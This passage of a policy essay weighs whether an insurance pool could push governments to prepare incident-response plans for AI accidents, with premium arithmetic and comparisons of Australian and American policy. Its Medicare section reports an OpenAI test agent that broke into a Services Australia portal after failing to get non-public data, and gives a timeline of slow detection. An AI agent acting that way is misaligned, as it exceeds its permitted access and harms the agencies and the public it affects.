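Participants at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised the problem that disconnecting one computer may not stop an AI agent, because it can act through several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The authority therefore also needs to be able to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions. It needs to do this quickly, because attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after first infecting a system, according to research by the software company Elastic cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An official who had to reach a minister first would be too late. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to decide in advance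 who may contain an attack.

A government could abuse these powers, for example by disconnecting a news site that criticizes it before an election. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that emergency powers over AI should require objective evidence of a threat and be limited in scope and duration. It notes that several American states limited their governors' emergency powers only after COVID-19. Pennsylvania's voters, for instance, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. A pool that simply rewarded broad powers would give governments an excuse to acquire them, so the specimen plan includes a time limit.

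### The Medicare break-in

An accident in Australia in 2026 shows which parts of such a plan would have mattered. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament.

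| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the break-in after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
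| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and said the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. A policy that covered service outages would not have paid out.

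A staffed reporting office could have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office learning of the break-in. But 83 days had already passed before that email, and Australia could have saved those only by detecting the break-in itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had been altering hospital records.

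### How official plans compare

Australia's government responded with a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Albanese said these included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the third recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another is to explore legal protections for developers that disclose accidents and near misses.

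The government also plans an AI safety regulator and a bill in 2027. It is considering six duties for AI companies, including notifying the government quickly and having their models independently evaluated. Until such a law takes effect, companies can decide whether to report a break-in by one of their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

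The American approach began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans so that failures would do as little damage as possible to critical services. Raunak and Cihon presented this passage at the NIST workshop (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for accidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices include preserving evidence, shutting down the agents involved, and checking that controls work before restarting.

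These ten practices overlap with much of the specimen plan, but they are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. Even if a developer follows all of them, a pension office may still have no way to pay people if its software fails.

Other American documents deal with some of the remaining parts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises with AI companies and infrastructure operators, one of which tested a draft guide to working together after an AI security incident. CISA's October 2026 strategy includes keeping essential functions running during disruptions, but it gives lower priority to "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for an emergency whatever its cause, as MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported. That lower priority could be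 a mistake for AI accidents, because officials may have to restore a service before they know why it failed.

A proposed federal rule, based on a 2022 law, would make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

It is less clear what powers American officials would have in an AI emergency. *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student's opinion article in The Progressive, claims that companies in California must report AI catastrophes within 15 days but that no government body can do anything about them. The Cato Institute's account suggests otherwise, since many states' emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Governors therefore probably have some power to act, but under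 laws that legislators wrote with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

### Who could review a secret plan?

ARC's Board, most of whose members come from insured countries, approves plans for distributing rice or animal feed. This arrangement would be a poor model for approving AI plans, which might list a country's essential suppliers and weakest computer systems. A government would not want its neighbours to read such a list, and anyone who stole the pool's files would learn every member's weak points.

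A pool could avoid most of this problem by testing results. Reviewers can check whether nurses can admit patients when a hospital's network is down, and time how long an authority takes to isolate a system, without learning how the network is laid out or how the isolation is done. The government could give the pool a short summary, withhold the technical annexes and invite reviewers to the drills.

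A national auditor could check the annexes and certify that they meet the pool's standard. Australia's audit office, for example, has examined how Services Australia manages cyber incidents. In countries where the auditor is weak or answers to the ministers it audits, the pool might need outside experts with security clearance from the host government. That government would be choosing its own examiners, so the pool would want a say.

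These checks can fail to reveal that a country has overlooked an essential system. For example, a country can perform well in a drill about its pension system without having considered its water supply. Only someone who has seen the full list of essential systems can notice that one is missing.

### When would a government comply?

A government gains by joining the pool and meeting its conditions if:

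- value of cover + its own gain from preparing > premium + cost of compliance + value of autonomy

The value of autonomy is what the government would pay to avoid having outsiders judge its plans and laws. The premium is easier to calculate. If the policy offers US$30 million of cover and we assume a 5 percent chance each year that it pays in full, the expected payout is US$1.5 million a year. A premium of 1.5 times that is US$2.25 million.

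The cover might be worth more to the government than its expected payout, because cash is scarce in an emergency. If the government values each dollar of payout at US$1.40, the cover is worth US$2.1 million a year to it. Suppose also that preparing costs the government US$600,000 a year, that it expects this to prevent US$300,000 a year in losses, and that it values its autonomy at US$100,000.

| US$ million a year | Government pays the premium | Donors pay half | Donors pay all |
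|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cover | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Own gain from preparing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Premium paid by the government | −2.25 | −1.125 | 0 |
| Cost of compliance | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Value of autonomy | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Net gain | −0.55 | 0.575 | 1.70 |

The government stays out if it has to pay the full premium and joins if donors pay half. Donors would need to pay just over US$550,000, or about 24 percent of the premium, to change its decision. Without donor money, it would join only if it valued each dollar of payout at more than about US$1.77.

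This government would not prepare without the pool, because preparing costs US$600,000 and saves it only US$300,000. If preparing saved it US$800,000, it would have reason to write the plan anyway, and the pool could not be credited with the plan. The condition changes behaviour only where preparing costs a government more than it saves and the insurance is worth enough to the government to cover the difference.

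Neighbouring countries could still benefit from a plan that costs the government more than it saves the government. Suppose they would avoid US$500,000 a year in losses if this government reported accidents promptly. The plan would then save US$800,000 in total at a cost of US$600,000, but the government would ignore the US$500,000 saved by its neighbours. Olson's selective incentive is meant for this situation.

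However, the subsidy has to continue. ARC's membership recovered only after donors began paying more of the premiums. If donors stopped paying, the government would pay US$2.25 million for cover worth US$2.1 million to it, so it would leave even if the plan cost nothing to maintain. It might then stop the exercises too, and within a few years the plan would list officials who had left and telephone numbers that no longer worked.

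### States whose companies could cause accidents

The calculation applies to a government that insures itself against losses in its own country. It gives a government no reason to stop its companies from causing accidents abroad, because other countries bear those losses.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the break-in and 29 more to email Services Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A better Australian plan could have shortened the last nine days, while American rules on monitoring AI agents and notifying victims could have shortened the first 83. The American practices of October 2026 include notifying anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but they are voluntary.

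Australia can put some pressure on foreign developers on its own, because it is a rich market and its planned regulator could impose large fines. Fiji or Malawi would have much less influence over OpenAI. Members of a pool could negotiate together, perhaps by agreeing to buy AI services only from developers that promise to report accidents within 24 hours. Such an agreement might protect them better than the payout would, but they could make one without any insurance.

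A pool could also charge states according to the harm their companies might cause abroad, somewhat as the nuclear compensation treaty bases contributions on reactor capacity. This would give the United States a reason to supervise its developers more closely. But the American government would probably refuse, because it would have to pay for losses that it can now leave to the companies and their victims.

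### What could a pool offer the United States or China?

Both governments can raise money quickly in an emergency, so a dollar of payout is worth little more than a dollar to them. They would value the US$30 million of cover at about US$1.5 million a year and lose US$750,000 a year by buying it, not counting the cost of a plan. A larger policy would increase the loss. In an accident big enough to strain either country's budget, a pool of states could not pay enough to help much.

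Either might want something other than cash. A pool with dozens of members could give early warning that a widely used model was failing. It could also offer developers legal protection if they disclosed accidents promptly, much as the nuclear treaty attracts governments by protecting suppliers from lawsuits. But this protection could make developers less careful, and victims might receive less compensation.

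Recent American commitments suggest several motives for managing AI risks that don't depend on insurance. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, agreeing to work with independent auditors and try to stop their AI tools from accessing other systems in unintended ways. Opposition to data centres and worries about rogue agents had been growing, so the administration had reason to reassure the public, although President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

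The new White House AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and how the federal government should oversee it. It is also reviewing how agencies learn of AI failures. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the United States to stay ahead because he thinks falling behind would increase the risks from its adversaries, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Scott Kupor, the vice chair, wants developers to report problems and the government to verify their safety claims. He also argued that slowing down would not stop other countries, in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

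Officials with these priorities might accept shared warnings about accidents, which would help protect American infrastructure, but they would be much less likely to let a foreign board approve their plans. They probably value their autonomy at far more than the US$100,000 in the example, and no affordable premium subsidy would make up for losing it.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose other ways to cooperate. They want the United States to develop technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, and to prepare diplomatic options in case automated AI research becomes dangerous. They also want it to extend its lead over China, partly to gain influence in negotiations. These proposals are not government policy, but they address a possible reason for the two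 countries to cooperate, which is that each country's AI systems could harm the other.

China would face the same financial calculation as the United States, and its membership would make plans harder to review. In October 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia or its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. Australia would be unlikely to give a Chinese reviewer a list of its vulnerable hospitals, and China would have similar reasons to keep its plans from the United States. China and the United States would be more useful to a pool as donors, or by requiring their own developers to report accidents to victims abroad.

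### Would governments prepare only on paper?

A government could copy another country's plan, get its certificate and never train anyone to use the plan. In Australia, having a plan has been weak evidence of being ready. TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* (2024) reports that 82 percent of the country's government bodies had a plan for cyber incidents in a 2023 survey. Most of these plans were recent, and 69 percent had been put into action at least every two years. Yet in June 2024 auditors found that the arrangements at Services Australia and another agency were only "partially effective", and that neither agency was well placed to keep working after a major incident. Two years later, OpenAI's email sat in the Services Australia inbox for almost 36 hours.

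Unannounced drills would expose many plans that exist only on paper, but they would also raise the cost of compliance. If they doubled that cost in the example to US$1.2 million, donors would have to pay about half the premium instead of a quarter, unless the drills also saved the government money. The pool would also have to be willing to fail a member, and ARC's leniency over unpaid premiums suggests this would be hard.

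### Would insurance encourage carelessness?

An insured government might connect an untested AI system to its electricity grid, expecting the pool to pay if something went wrong. Low payout limits reduce this temptation. If an accident cost US$200 million and the policy paid US$30 million, the country would still bear 85 percent of the loss. Ministers would also have to explain a blackout to voters.

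Developers may be a bigger concern. If a pool had already paid the victims' governments, the developer might face less pressure to compensate them or to prevent another accident. Seeking repayment from the developer would reduce this risk only where contracts and courts allowed it.

### Refusing the least prepared

If an AI pool copied ARC's entry rule, it could exclude the countries with the fewest engineers and the least money. Their neighbours would be worse off too, since an unprepared country may be slow to warn them about an accident.

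Technical help is the most direct answer. Like ARC, an AI pool could train officials, and it could lend specialists, supply a model plan and run the first drill. A pool could also raise the amount of cover as a government prepared more:

- US$5 million for a staffed reporting office and a named authority
- US$15 million for these plus tested alternatives for essential services and a budget for the payout
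- US$30 million for the full plan, including exercises and limited powers to isolate systems.

More cover is a reward only if the government values it above its price. In the example, raising cover from US$15 million to US$30 million would be worth US$1.05 million a year to the government but add US$1.125 million to its premium. The government would have no reason to buy the extra cover, even if the extra preparation were free. If donors paid half the premium, the extra cover would cost the government about US$560,000 a year, leaving a gain of about US$490,000 before counting the extra preparation. Graded access would therefore need subsidies too, because without them governments would stop at the lowest level.

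### Better response without prevention

The specimen plan would help a country recover from an AI accident, but most of it would not help prevent one. ARC can accept this limitation because governments cannot prevent droughts. They have much more control over how they use AI.

A pool could add prevention to its conditions. The American practices include several that would suit government agencies, such as giving each AI agent only the access it needs and assessing the risks before deploying it. Agencies could also retire old systems that are easy to break into. The Medicare portal was one, and after the break-in the responsible minister asked officials to move its data to a newer platform.

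Setting such a condition is easier than getting agencies to meet it. In May 2026, the month before the break-in, Australia's government told its agencies to fix basic security weaknesses because AI was making attackers faster. Agencies had to follow this advice, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The break-in shows that a pool would have to inspect systems, which makes the problem of secrecy harder. It does not prove that the advice failed, because a month is too short to replace old systems across a government.

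A prevention condition would do the most good in countries with large AI developers, where it could require independent tests of new models and quick notice to victims. It would also cost those countries the most, and they need the insurance least. In countries without developers, it could make governments use AI more carefully but could not make the models safer.

### Grants instead of insurance

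Donors could pay governments to prepare without insuring them. In the example, a grant of just over US$400,000 a year would cover the US$300,000 that the government loses by preparing and the US$100,000 it wants for accepting outside review. A premium subsidy would have to exceed US$550,000, because it would also have to compensate the government for buying cover that costs US$150,000 more than the government thinks it is worth. The neighbours would gain US$500,000 a year from the plan, so they would benefit from paying for the grant but not the subsidy.

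The comparison reverses if the government values emergency cash more highly. At US$1.60 for each dollar of payout, the cover would be worth US$2.4 million, or US$150,000 more than the premium. A subsidy of just over US$250,000 would then be enough, while a grant would still have to exceed US$400,000. Insurance is therefore the cheaper incentive only for governments that would want it at full price.

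Grants are also simpler, because donors do not have to define an AI accident, estimate its probability or find a reinsurer. They can also start with the least prepared countries. ARC's record gives some reason to think grants would work, since several governments wrote plans without ever buying drought cover.

Grants don't provide US$30 million after an accident, though, and a government that has already received its grant has less reason to keep its plan current. Donors could pay in instalments, each due only after a successful drill. They could also put money into an emergency fund that pays only governments with tested plans. Such a fund would keep ARC's condition without charging a premium, but it would have to turn away an unprepared country during an emergency.
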